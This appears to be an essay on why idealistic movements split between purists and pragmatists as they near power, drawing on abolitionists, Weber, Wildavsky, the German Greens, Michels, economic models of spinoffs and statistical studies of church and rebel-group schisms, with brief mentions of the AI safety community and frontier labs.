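# Splits between purists and pragmatists as idealistic movements near power, from revolutions and churches to AI safety

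## Purists, pragmatists and what counts as a split

Idealistic movements often split when success is near. Some members hold to the founding terms, others bargain for influence, and the two groups begin to act separately. The American Anti-Slavery Society divided in May 1865, when ratification of a constitutional amendment against slavery was almost certain. Its members could dissolve it at once, dissolve it when ratification became official, or continue until Black Americans had all their civil rights, according to The Liberator Files' *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*. William Lloyd Garrison, the society's president, wanted to dissolve it, but the members sided with Wendell Phillips, who wanted to continue. A committee still nominated Garrison for another term, to "tumultuous applause", according to The Liberator Files' *Continued record of AASS meeting*. Garrison declined,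 and the members elected Phillips. Garrison's supporters retired with him, writes the historian James Brewer Stewart in a passage that House Divided reprints, and Phillips spent the next five years leading a much smaller society in its campaign for Black equality.

Each side thought it was the faithful one. Henry Clarke Wright wrote to Garrison that March that it was fitting for the society to end as slavery ended. A few days before the meeting, Oliver Johnson wrote to urge Garrison to insist that dissolving the society was not shirking duty but readjusting to what duty now required. Garrison recorded that Phillips used his speech to stress Black people's right to vote.

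A purist is a member who would rather lose influence than give up a founding commitment. A pragmatist is a member who would compromise on a founding commitment to gain or keep the influence needed to serve the movement's aim. Neither word is a criticism, and both take some judgement to apply. In the 1865 dispute, Phillips is recognisably the purist, because he would not count abolition without the vote as the end of the work. Garrison makes an odd pragmatist, because he gave up his office and gained no influence by it. The words describe a person's position in a particular dispute, and the same person can take the other position in another. Garrison had been the purist on the question of politics in an earlier quarrel, when the brothers Lewis and Arthur Tappan left the society to form a rival one. They left partly because they hoped to use politics against slavery and partly because they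 objected to women as speakers, according to an editorial note on FromThePage, a site for transcribed manuscripts.

### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the contrast its classic form in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919. He was speaking in the upheaval after Germany's defeat in the First World War, and he aimed much of the lecture at young revolutionaries. He distinguished an ethic of conviction ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard English translation) from an ethic of responsibility. People who follow the first do what is right and leave the outcome to God. Those who follow the second must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including results that come about through other people's ordinary failings.

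Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. He wrote that you would make no impression on such a person by proving that a planned action will strengthen reactionaries and set back the working class. If good intentions lead to bad results, the syndicalist blames the world or the stupidity of others. To the syndicalist, the action still achieved its purpose of keeping a flame of protest alive.

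Weber guessed that nine in ten of the conviction politicians around him were windbags, but he warned both camps. A movement that ignores consequences may discredit its own goal for generations, and he had noticed that people who preach love against violence tend to call suddenly for one last violent deed to end all violence. The politician of responsibility faces a different danger. A leader needs followers to win power, the followers want rewards, and what the leader can achieve then depends on what they want. After victory, Weber thought, a crusader's followers easily become ordinary seekers of office and spoils. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to listen to purists, because bargaining for power may change the people who do it.

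Weber ended the lecture by concluding that the ethics of conviction and the ethics of responsibility complete each other. He was most moved by the mature person who takes consequences seriously but at some point says, in the words traditionally attributed to Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." On this view, a pragmatist who would compromise on anything is an opportunist, and much of the argument inside a movement is about where to stop compromising.

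Weber's distinction only partly overlaps with the one between purists and pragmatists, because his terms describe a person's reasons, while "purist" and "pragmatist" describe what a person is willing to give up. A member may refuse every compromise because they have calmly judged that the first one will ruin the movement. That member is a purist who reasons by the ethic of responsibility. Such people are common enough that one should not assume purists are indifferent to outcomes.

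### Wildavsky's purists and politicians

In *The Goldwater Phenomenon* (1965), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a similar contrast from interviews. In 1964 the Republican Party nominated Barry Goldwater, a staunch conservative, for president, although almost nobody expected him to beat Lyndon Johnson. Wildavsky and four helpers held about 150 interviews with Goldwater delegates in the lobby of a San Francisco hotel during the convention. He classified roughly 80 percent of them as purists and the rest as "politicians". The hotel housed only three state delegations, and Wildavsky said this was not a systematic sample, so his portraits of the delegates are more useful than the percentages, which deserve little weight.

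One purist, a delegate from rural Pennsylvania, had refused a deal with his local party machine, which had offered to leave his group's candidate for Congress alone if his group did the same for the machine's candidate. He lost a contest he believed he could have won easily. He said he had thought about it many times since, because by agreeing he "could have done some good at least". A California politician who had done party work for more than fifteen years also supported Goldwater strongly, but he was willing to settle for part of what he wanted. He was on his way to a meeting to urge colleagues to accept a liberal candidate, because he thought a minority party could not afford to squabble.

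The politicians had limits too. A delegate from New Jersey thought that race riots or a worse war in Vietnam might win his party votes, but said he would rather lose than have either happen. Politicians would accept defeat to avoid harm to people in the country, while purists would accept it rather than see their own leaders fail in integrity or consistency. Both sides therefore had principles, contrary to the common picture, and the difference between them is close to Weber's distinction.

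Wildavsky, who was not a neutral observer, suspected that the purists were retreating from politics while appearing to engage in it. He saw no reason to expect better results in 1968 or 1972 so long as they dominated the conservative wing and kept it from appealing to more voters. The purists' cause later fared better than he expected. The Heritage Foundation's *Barry M. Goldwater* points out that Republicans gained 47 House seats two years after Goldwater's defeat, and that Ronald Reagan won the presidency as an unapologetic conservative sixteen years after it. The foundation is conservative and has reason to trace Reagan's victory back to Goldwater, but much else happened in those sixteen years, and Wildavsky's forecast was conditional. Still, the Pennsylvania delegate had told his interviewer that he would fight for his principles for ten years, or even fifty, so any claim that purists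 throw away influence should specify the period it covers.

### Leaving, staying and being put out

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for what a dissatisfied member can do in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things by argument, protest or vote. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a member slow to leave and so gives voice time to work. A believable threat to leave makes leaders listen, but a member who has left can no longer vote or argue inside the organisation. Hirschman also warned that the members who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics when it needs them.

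Johnson, who edited the Anti-Slavery Society's newspaper, the *Standard*, used exit and voice within days of each other. He resigned because he could not represent Phillips's views, as he told his colleague Samuel May on 17 May 1865. Johnson then filled his last issue with a protest by May and a farewell column that argued his faction's case.

Hirschman's scheme starts from a member who has a choice. Splits do not always allow one, and four forms need separate names:

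- In a departure, members leave by their own decision.
- In an expulsion, the organisation removes particular members under its rules.
- In a purge, leaders remove a whole body of opponents, often without regard to the rules and sometimes by prison or execution.
- In a spin-off, the organisation agrees to set up some of its people or work as a separate body, usually with terms about money and property.

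These categories overlap in practice. Leaders can make life so unpleasant for a faction that it resigns, which is formally a departure but in effect closer to an expulsion.

### How they part, and how they feel afterwards

It is easy to confuse how a split is carried out with how the sides get on afterwards. The means range from negotiation and voting, through lawsuits, to coercion such as seizure or imprisonment, and finally to killing. Relations afterwards range from friendly to hostile.

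A separation is orderly if the sides settle it by negotiation, vote or accepted rules, without killing, imprisonment or seizure. Even a bitter lawsuit counts as orderly, because both sides submit to a court. A separation is violent if one side kills, imprisons or takes up arms against the other, as happened in Ireland after the 1921 treaty with Britain. Some cases fall in between, such as when one faction seizes the buildings and the bank account but harms nobody. A separation is amicable only if the two sides stay on good terms and are willing to cooperate, regardless of how they separated.

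The abolitionists' split was hostile but very orderly, with notice, debate, a vote, an election and a resignation. Good procedure kept the quarrel from doing physical harm, but it did not save the friendships. Johnson called Phillips's conduct "disgraceful" within days, and a week later wrote to Garrison of his "deep indignation" and described Phillips as the leader of an "anti-Garrison faction". Garrison had once been close enough to Phillips to name a son Wendell Phillips Garrison.

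### What "near power" means

A movement is near power when its choices are about to bind people outside it or change their lives. For a party, this usually means a place in government or a majority that can pass laws. A church is near power when a ruler offers it legal standing, income or officers who will enforce its teaching. A reform society can be near power without ever holding office, as the abolitionists were when other people were about to write their demand into the constitution.

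A company is near power when its money, customers and technical lead allow it to set terms that rivals and governments must respond to. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, can reach that point without winning an election.

Expectations matter here as well as position, because people give up less by holding to principle when they expect to lose anyway. Wildavsky thought the near-certainty of defeat in 1964 had helped the purists, because the usual argument for a candidate who might win no longer had much force.

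### Three tests of whether the aims survived

People on each side of a split tend to say that the other side betrayed the cause. Three tests help to check this.

The first test is whether the written commitments in the founding document still stand, with the same wording and binding force. It is the easiest test to run and to pass, because an organisation can leave the text unchanged and ignore it.

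The second concerns what people do when keeping the commitment would lose them votes, money or allies. A promise that has never been tested like this gives little evidence either way.

The third is whether the movement's goals were achieved and whether the movement helped achieve them. This matters most but is the hardest to judge, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the movement.

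The German Greens show how far the answers can diverge. Non-violence was one of the party's founding principles. Its programme of March 1998, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a hostile source, ruled out support for "militarily enforced peace or combat operations". That October, shortly before the party entered national government for the first time, its leaders voted in parliament to allow German participation in NATO air attacks over Kosovo. The bombing had begun by the time delegates met at Bielefeld in May 1999. In *The Kosovo War and the Greens*, Joschka Fischer (1999), by then foreign minister, asked them to support it. The leadership's motion, which called for a temporary pause in the air strikes, won 444 votes, against 318 for a rival motion calling for an immediate and unconditional end. The German journal Blätter (1999) printed the resolution as *Die grundsätzliche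 Orientierung am Pazifismus werden wir nicht aufgeben* ("We will not give up our basic orientation towards pacifism").

Pacifism survived in the party's written positions, at least as an orientation, but not in its conduct when principle required a sacrifice. The party stayed in a government at war, and The Independent's *Vilified Green leaders demand pause in air strikes* noted that delegates had left open whether their resolution bound Fischer. The results were mixed. In 2000 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, reached an agreement with the energy companies to phase out nuclear power, a goal the party had held since its founding and could hardly have negotiated from opposition. Two founding members, one a pacifist and the other an anti-nuclear campaigner, could reasonably disagree about whether the Greens had stayed true to their principles in those two years.

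### Limits of the comparison

The Greens also illustrate a selection problem. Green Left's *German Greens divided on Balkans conflict* reported that in April 1999 a regional spokesman, Roland Appel, warned of a real threat that the party would break in two. At Bielefeld a protester's paint bomb perforated Fischer's eardrum, according to The Irish Times' *Greens compromise on bombing campaign*, and police detained sixty people. Many anti-war members resigned. But the party held together, so it appears on few lists of famous splits.

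This matters for any claim about causes. Even if every well-known split took place near power, that would not show that movements near power usually split, because the count leaves out those that reached power and stayed whole. Historical cases can show how a split unfolds, and they can refute a claim that splits always take a certain course, but they cannot by themselves show how likely a split is.

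The labels are biased, since opponents often choose them. Wildavsky's purists described themselves as people of principle, and the Greens' uncompromising wing was known as the "Fundis", short for fundamentalists. Safety advocates who want AI development to slow or stop are now called "AI Doomers", a term NPR (2025) put in quotation marks. It is safer to ask what each side refused to give up, and what was lost as a result, than to rely on what the sides call each other.

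OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. A group of its staff later left and founded Anthropic, and both companies are now frontier labs. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, which ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* describes as a philosophical movement to do as much good as possible. According to NPR, Anthropic's chief executive signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI. The company therefore starts from the same concern as some of its sharpest critics. Not every quarrel over AI is between purists and pragmatists. Katie McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, some of which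 never shared the safety community's aims.

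## Why getting close to power divides a movement

Five things tend to change as a movement nears success: it has to turn its goal into a decision, new people join, its leaders acquire something to lose, its opponent weakens, and it has offices and money to hand out. Each change gives members a reason to disagree. But people can disagree for decades inside one organisation, so disagreement alone doesn't explain why anyone leaves.

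### A goal becomes a decision

A movement far from power can leave its goal vague, which puts off fewer supporters. Once lawmakers are ready to act, the movement has to say exactly what it wants. Members of the American Anti-Slavery Society had agreed on abolition for decades before they had to decide, in 1865, whether abolition included the vote.

The National Organization for Women (NOW) split twice in this way in its early years, although its members all wanted equality for women, according to *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a review of research on conflict inside social movements. When radical chapters on the East Coast persuaded NOW to support abortion rights, a group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of the conference. They later formed the Women's Equity Action League, which took in women uncomfortable with such polarising issues. NOW also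 decided to support the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional amendment requiring equality in all areas of the law. The amendment would have invalidated special protections for working women that unions had long championed, so many members with union ties sided with their unions and left NOW.

The people who react to a decision like this are the ones who lose something by it. The union women had a second loyalty, which had caused no difficulty while "equality" was undefined.

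NOW was barely established when it made these choices, so a specific decision can divide a movement however far it is from success. But a hard decision need not cause a split. The organisers of one march on Washington fought at length over whether to add bisexual and transgender people to a title that named only lesbians and gay men, which affected the fundraising, the demands and the choice of speakers. Ghaziani and Kretschmer class this as infighting rather than schism. They think such fights can help activists work out what their group is for, and that groups split when they handle disagreements badly. The need to decide therefore explains what people in a movement argue about better than whether they split.

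### New members arrive

A movement that is succeeding attracts new members. Some join because it now looks likely to win, some because it can offer them a career, and many want only the most popular part of its programme. Older members may then be outvoted on questions they had thought settled.

An organisation can also become too large for its way of settling arguments. According to Kretschmer, the decentralised structure of the Clamshell Alliance, a campaign against nuclear power, made it hard to manage members' diverging preferences, and the group eventually fell apart.

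The German Social Democrats, the first socialist party with a million members, protected themselves by making newcomers wait. Their branches often regarded someone with eight or ten years' membership as "young", according to the sociologist Robert Michels, who had been active in the party. In *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels (1966) added that the party's revolutionaries, who were its purists, wanted a powerful central executive because they feared that new and theoretically unreliable members would otherwise take over as the party grew.

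Screening of this kind may make splits more likely. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer, the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that exclusive organisations, which put recruits through a long trial and demand strict agreement, produce more factions than inclusive ones. An inclusive organisation asks little of its members and lets them belong to other groups, so they can disagree without having to choose between groups. Members of an exclusive organisation cannot divide their allegiance, and some would rather switch to another group than fight within their own. If Zald and Ash are right, the number of newcomers matters less than how much agreement the organisation demands of them.

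Newcomers can also make a movement more radical. In the 1990s, outsiders hired by some American unions helped make them more radical.

### Leaders come to depend on the organisation

Michels gave the classic account of how a movement's leaders come to want something different from what its members want, and he did not blame bad character. Workers are weak individually, so they need organisation, which he called "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". Ten thousand people cannot meet regularly and decide things together, so they appoint delegates.

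At first, members keep their delegates under close control. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and needed written authority signed by every member to open wage negotiations. But as the work grows more technical, members lose the ability to check it. The delegates become salaried professionals who are hard to replace, and begin to think of their posts as their property.

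Even an offer to resign can strengthen a movement's leaders. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats because the party's rank and file disagreed with them about the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels thought that leaders who do this appear to submit to their followers while reminding them that they cannot manage without their leaders.

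He summed up his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the Social Democrats' leaders came to treat the party as an end in itself, and they sought parliamentary compromise with the imperial government because confrontation in the streets could endanger it. They also had a personal reason for caution, since officials would lose their salaries as well as their cause if a gamble destroyed the party. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts, despite its title, that parties give their full-time officials social mobility and relative affluence, and that workers who take such jobs typically stop being working class.

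This explains why officials so often become pragmatists, but it explains splits less well. Michels believed that united leaders nearly always defeat the rank and file, and that leaders know they might lose control of a divided party. Leaders who depend on an organisation therefore have good reason to hold it together. In his account the serious threat to them comes from rival leaders, so a split probably needs somebody with a following who would rather start a new organisation than wait.

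Zald and Ash also started from the limits of this theory. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, Garner and Zald (2012) recall that their 1966 paper grew out of an exam answer that Ash, who later took the name Garner, wrote for Zald's seminar. The class had discussed how internal and external pressures could make a movement organisation vanish, decline, grow, split, merge with another, or become more radical or more democratic. Growing cautious was only one possible result, and the task was to find out which conditions led to each.

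### Unions that became more radical

Scholars had long used American trade unions as the standard example of a movement that had become a cautious bureaucracy, as Michels's theory would predict. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) looked at local unions that had instead adopted radical goals and tactics. They studied fourteen locals in northern California, which belonged to three parent unions of service, hotel and food workers, and interviewed 29 organisers and officials.

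Most locals traditionally concentrated on negotiating contracts and handling members' grievances. To measure change, Voss and Sherman looked at how many staff worked on organising instead, what training the local offered, and whether it used unconventional tactics such as public campaigns against companies. About a third of the locals had successfully changed, writes Voss (2013) in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*. Three things had happened together in those locals:

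- A crisis brought in new leaders, either through a local election or because the parent union stepped in.
- The local had staff with experience in other social movements, who took labour's decline as a reason to change. In every fully transformed local, at least half the staff came from outside the membership.
- The parent union supported the change with money and trained organisers.

Voss reports that change did not happen without all three.

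The study shows that Michels's law has exceptions, but much of what Voss and Sherman saw fits his account. Most of the locals failed to change. Members wanted the services they were used to, and many staff feared for their power or their jobs. In some cases the parent union took over a local and installed leaders committed to organising, so a small group was still in charge but had different aims. Michels had combined two claims, that a few people come to rule an organisation and that they make it cautious. The unions are good evidence against the second claim but provide little evidence about the first. Dimick disputes the first in *Revitalizing Union Democracy*, arguing that oligarchy in American unions depends on the country's labour law and is not inevitable.

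Fourteen locals in one region, all with parent unions then promoting aggressive organising, are too narrow a sample to show how often unions in general escape. These unions were also losing power rather than gaining it. Officials who want their organisation to survive may prefer caution while it works, and accept radical change once caution seems to threaten the organisation's survival.

### The common enemy weakens

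A strong opponent gives people who disagree a reason to put up with each other. Marx and Engels expected workers to compete less with each other as they came to see their employers as a common opponent. The same reasoning suggests that when the opponent weakens, people have less reason to stay united and postponed quarrels return. Those who want more than the opponent's defeat then clash with those who think the work is done, as Wendell Phillips did with Garrison in 1865.

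This is plausible, but the evidence is thin and some of it points the other way. The sociologist Deborah Balser compared four American organisations: Students for a Democratic Society, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, Earth First! and the American Federation of Labor. She concluded that outside conditions help drive factional conflict, according to Ghaziani and Kretschmer and to a separate work by Kretschmer. Some of these conditions, such as access to the political system and the chance to pass favourable laws, fit the idea that success divides, but others include government infiltration and repression. A strong enemy can evidently divide a movement too, perhaps because members disagree about how to respond to an attack. The Republican purists Wildavsky described flourished in 1964 against an opponent who looked almost unbeatable.

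### Offices and money become worth fighting over

A party that expects to govern has posts, salaries and budgets to distribute, and it will disappoint some people who hoped for them. From 1906 the German Social Democrats ran a school in Berlin to train party and union officials. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, Michels counted 52 who already worked for the labour movement and 49 who got a job in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and he noticed that such students tended to be discontented with the party.

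How much harm this does depends partly on whether the winners share. The political scientists Giovanna Invernizzi and Carlo Prato have modelled a party whose factions decide how to divide power and resources, in work that Costa summarises in *Bending the Iron Law*. Sharing posts, funding and control of policy gives the losing faction a reason to campaign hard, which it lacks if the winners take everything. The model predicts more sharing in winner-takes-all electoral systems, in smaller parties, and where it is easy to see who did the work. Factions that disagree about several issues can also share influence across them, which may keep the losers from leaving.

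So higher stakes can push factions together, which we wouldn't expect if spoils alone caused splits. But the model is about parties fighting elections, where the winning faction needs the losing faction's effort. A leadership that doesn't need its dissenters has less reason to share anything with them.

Scarce resources also cause fights. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe research in which groups competing for money, media attention and recruits switched from radical to moderate positions, or the reverse, and left members unsure what the organisation stood for. Motives are also hard to judge, because someone who wants an office for its salary and someone who wants to keep it out of the wrong hands will both fight for it and say they are serving the cause.

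### When a disagreement becomes a departure

In *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (2010), the economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson tried to say when a disagreement is big enough to make somebody leave. They wrote about employees who quit to found a new firm in the same industry. They called these firms spinoffs, but the parent company often opposed the move, so most were departures rather than agreed separations.

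Lasting disagreement is hard to model. Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, noted that rational people who talk to each other should end up agreeing, because each should treat the others' opinions as evidence. They therefore assumed that colleagues share their evidence but differ over how far to trust it. In their model, one manager has better information and gives it more weight, while the others cannot tell that it is better and weight everyone's evidence equally.

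The 2009 working paper *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* models mathematically when a manager will leave a firm over its strategy. The managers are all trying to find the best strategy, which none of them can observe directly, and the firm follows a weighted average of their recommendations. Let Δ be the distance between the strategy one manager thinks best and the one the firm adopts. The manager believes this choice loses the firm Δ², so doubling the distance quadruples the perceived loss. If starting a new firm costs k, the manager leaves once Δ² is at least k.

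People may therefore leave without having changed their minds. If a new owner or chief executive reduces a manager's influence, the firm's strategy moves away from what the manager wants, and the gap may exceed k at once. This fits the evidence that Klepper and Thompson collected. In the semiconductor industry, for example, firms produced more spinoffs around when an outside company acquired them, and firms that hired a chief executive from outside also had higher spinoff rates.

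Taking an investor's money can start a split, as it did at Ransom Olds's company. Olds gave up control to a wealthy businessman, Samuel Smith, to finance the company's move into cars. He later clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects. He was out by 1904 and founded a rival firm, Reo. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer also left, after the Smiths withdrew support at the last minute for a car the two had proposed.

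The model also implies that clearer evidence makes early departures more likely and late ones less likely, without changing the chance that somebody eventually leaves. Clearer evidence helps people learn the right answer, but it also makes them respond more strongly to what they have seen so far.

None of this shows that dissenters are right. Klepper and Thompson assumed that the dissenter had better information, and they acknowledge that the new firms' superior performance is "virtually built into the model". In an earlier version, they assumed instead that everybody was overconfident, which can also lead people to leave.

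The dissenter in these models usually has a new idea, whereas a purist typically wants to keep an old one. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, pointed out that people have often founded firms to continue something their employer was abandoning. When Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, some of its technical employees left and kept making them. Either side of a disagreement can leave, depending on who controls the organisation.

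### A worked example

In an invented example, some dissenters value their organisation's current strategy at 60 and their own at 130. They lose 50 if they leave. If they stay, they have a probability p of changing the organisation's strategy.

If p is their chance of winning the argument, staying is worth 60 + 70p to them and leaving is worth 130 − 50 = 80. They therefore leave if p is below about 0.29. With a one in three chance of winning, they would stay.

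Now suppose the movement gets close to power and everything it does matters ten times as much, while the loss from leaving is still 50. The strategies are now worth 600 and 1,300, so the dissenters leave if 700(1 − p) is greater than 50, which means p is below about 0.93. They would leave even with a nine in ten chance of winning. The loss from leaving has become small compared with what they think is at stake, although they are no less patient than before and the ratio between the two strategies' values is unchanged.

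The result is sensitive to what one assumes about everything else:

| Change to the example | Dissenters leave if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Stakes ten times higher | 0.93 |
| Stakes and cost of leaving both ten times higher | 0.29 |
| Original stakes, with loyalty worth 15 to them | 0.07 |
| Stakes ten times higher, with loyalty worth 15 | 0.91 |
| Original stakes, with 20 gained by escaping a rival | 0.57 |

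Leaving may well become harder as the stakes rise, because success gives members salaries, shares or posts to lose. Loyalty also discourages people from leaving. It matters a good deal at the original stakes but hardly at all at higher ones, unless it too grows as the struggle goes on. Personal rivalry makes people more likely to leave, and those who dislike their leaders may sincerely mistake this for a difference of principle. Klepper and Thompson list personal tensions as the reason an engineer left Intel to found the chip company Zilog.

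The basic example also assumes that the dissenters can carry out their strategy in full on their own. If their new organisation has only an even chance of doing so and otherwise achieves nothing, leaving at the higher stakes is worth 650 − 50 = 600, the same as staying with no influence. Anybody with even a slight chance of persuading their colleagues should then stay. People can therefore reach opposite decisions when they disagree only about how much a small new organisation could achieve.

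The value of p can also change. A believable threat to leave, as Hirschman described, may raise it, and it probably falls for those who remain when some dissenters leave. Waiting also has value because next year's evidence might settle the argument. Klepper and Thompson left the value of waiting out of their model to keep it manageable.

A movement also differs from a car company in that its members care about what happens in the world, whichever organisation brings it about, including one they have left. Ransom Olds, by contrast, could treat whatever his old firm did next as competition.

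## What statistical studies say about when organisations split

Some researchers have avoided the selection problem in lists of famous splits by following a whole set of organisations and comparing those that split with those that did not.

### American Protestant denominations

In the most detailed of these studies, *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, Sutton and Chaves (2004) followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations that each had at least 1,000 members at some point. They counted a schism when some of a denomination's congregations broke away to form a new national body. This happened 68 times in 9,358 denomination-years, or about 0.7 percent a year. They extended a study by Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow (1988), which covered 1890 to 1980 and tested fewer possible causes.

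Sutton and Chaves treated each year in a denomination's life as one observation, and estimated how the rate of schism varied with the denomination's size, history, structure and surroundings. Larger denominations split more often, and in the final model the rate was about 35 percent higher for each doubling of membership. The 1988 study also found that size mattered, but neither study explains why. Large churches may contain more kinds of people, or their headquarters may struggle to control distant congregations. Sutton and Chaves could not separate the two explanations.

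Sutton and Chaves found that denominations in the National Council of Churches, a liberal federation, or in its predecessor split about 70 percent less often than comparable denominations outside it. Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow had found a similar difference, but they counted any denomination that ever joined as a member for its whole history. Sutton and Chaves dated each membership, and the difference remained. Membership of a conservative federation had no significant effect, so they think the reason is liberal theology, which tolerates disagreement. This would fit Zald and Ash's argument that organisations demanding strict agreement split more.

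The evidence for that last step is weak, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for conservative federations runs from a cut as large as the one estimated for liberal federations to a tripling of the rate. Belonging to any federation, whatever its theology, could therefore still lower the rate.

### Mergers, foundings and central control

Sutton and Chaves's main argument is that churches split when their leaders try to consolidate them by merging denominations, creating a national body over existing congregations, or enforcing a national policy. Their best example is the Methodist Episcopal Church. Its northern and southern members had disagreed about slavery since 1784, and from 1816 they had a compromise that barred slaveholders from office only where state law let them free their slaves. They stayed in one church until the national body tried to settle the disagreement. In 1844 the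 General Conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had complied with the 1816 rule, and by 1846 the southerners had formed their own church.

The final model gives the yearly rate of schism, r, after t years. For a denomination with 1,000 members outside the liberal federation, the rate after a founding or merger is

r = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln t),

and after a schism it is

r = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 ln t).

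Adjusting both for a denomination with 100,000 members gives these yearly risks:

| Years since the event | After a founding or merger | After a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A new or newly merged denomination is thus about five times as likely to split as one that has just split. Sutton and Chaves think a schism protects a church for a while because it separates the people who were quarrelling and makes the remaining leaders more careful. They note that both effects fade within about twenty years, roughly the time a new generation takes to replace the one that remembers the change.

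The result is much better evidence about foundings than about mergers. When Sutton and Chaves estimated the two separately, the schism rate was lower just after a merger than just after a founding, and then fell more slowly. The differences were not statistically significant, so they dropped the merger terms and treated the two events alike. But failing to find a difference in a small number of cases doesn't show that mergers make schism more likely. The pattern could just mean that new churches are more prone to split.

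Central control did not have the expected effect either. Changes over the previous five years in the number, bureaucracy or centralisation of a denomination's agencies made no clear difference to whether it split. Denominations governed by bishops split about as often as those whose congregations governed themselves. Sutton and Chaves warn against reading too much into these results, because their sample left out the most centralised churches, such as the Catholics and Episcopalians, and because they had no data on failed attempts to centralise. Their measures of agency structure would not have captured the Methodist bishop's case.

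They also tested nineteen variables on only 68 schisms, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They found no link to recent wars, immigration, business failures or schisms in other denominations, which is some evidence against large effects of this kind.

### American protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson examined what happened to 53 randomly selected groups that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005), 49 percent won most or all of the new advantages they sought, and groups that suffered internal schisms were less likely to succeed. Frey and colleagues found the same in a 1992 reanalysis, and suggested that factions compete for resources and spend their time fighting each other.

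Splitting may cause failure, or failure may cause splitting, since a group that is losing has more to quarrel about. A third factor may also produce both. Gamson found that groups trying to displace their opponents, rather than win concessions from them, also succeeded less often, and such groups may attract members who leave over a compromise. With only 53 groups, it is hard to separate these possibilities.

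Gamson's evidence on structure conflicts with the evidence from churches. Kretschmer reports that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were the best at preventing schism in Gamson's sample, while flat groups were far more vulnerable. Studies of anti-war and anti-nuclear groups have tended to find the same. Churches may be different because their congregations often own their buildings and can survive without a headquarters, but the conflict could also arise because Sutton and Chaves studied a narrow range of churches.

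Deborah Balser's 1997 comparison of four American organisations is often cited beside these studies, although it isn't statistical. She argued that outside pressures can create or worsen the conflicts that lead to a schism, though they may not cause it directly. Because all four organisations split, her comparison can show how outside pressure contributes to conflict inside an organisation, but not how many organisations faced the same pressure and stayed together.

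### Ethnic organisations in the Middle East

The Minorities at Risk project, which collects data on politically significant ethnic groups, has yearly records on 112 Middle Eastern organisations from 1980 to 2004. They include armed groups and ordinary political parties. Thirty-six split at least once, and the Iraqi Communist Party split in five separate years. There were 52 splits in 1,649 organisation-years, or about 3 percent a year, which is roughly four times the rate among American denominations.

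In a statistical model of these records, the baseline risk of a split is about 2.5 percent a year. The risk is about 6 percent for an organisation that uses violence, 11 percent for one whose leaders were competing for control the year before, and 24 percent for one with both. Neither the organisation's legal status nor the amount of violence the state used against it made a clear difference.

Rival leaders predict a split, perhaps because their rivalry is its early stage. The finding is useful as a warning sign but doesn't explain much about why the leaders fell out. The result for violence is less secure, because violence is not a significant predictor when the model includes only each organisation's first split. Rival leadership is then the only significant predictor, and it raises the yearly risk of a split from 1.3 to 4.3 percent. The project also left out organisations that lasted less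 than three years, so many short-lived splinter groups are not counted as organisations in their own right.

Organisations in this region that had split once were more likely to split again, whereas a schism seemed to make American denominations less likely to split again for a time. The two results may not conflict. Some organisations are probably more quarrelsome than others for reasons nobody measured, and they would split several times even if each split briefly lowered the risk of another.

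The result on state violence conflicts with newer work. Schubiger (2023), in *One for All?*, argues that an armed group becomes more likely to fragment when the state collectively targets civilians it regards as the group's supporters. The Middle East records measure violence against the organisation itself, which may have a different effect. Members under attack have a reason to stay together, while attacks on their families and villages could divide them over whether to keep fighting.

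### Rebels who gain ground

The political scientist Michael Woldemariam has come closest to testing whether success divides a movement. He compiled data on 171 African rebel organisations that operated between 1946 and 2006. A third of them fragmented at least once, according to The Monkey Cage's *There's been a historic shift in Ethiopia-Eritrea relations* (2018). He counted a group as fragmented if part of it formed a new organisation, joined another or went over to the government.

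*Why Rebels Collide* (Woldemariam, 2011) combines a statistical analysis of Ethiopia's civil wars with case studies of seven rebel organisations, then tests the argument on militant organisations in the Middle East. Woldemariam concluded that stalemate holds rebels together, while both gains and losses of territory cause splits. Losses make members doubt that the organisation can achieve its aims, and gains change what its leaders stand to get from cooperating with each other.

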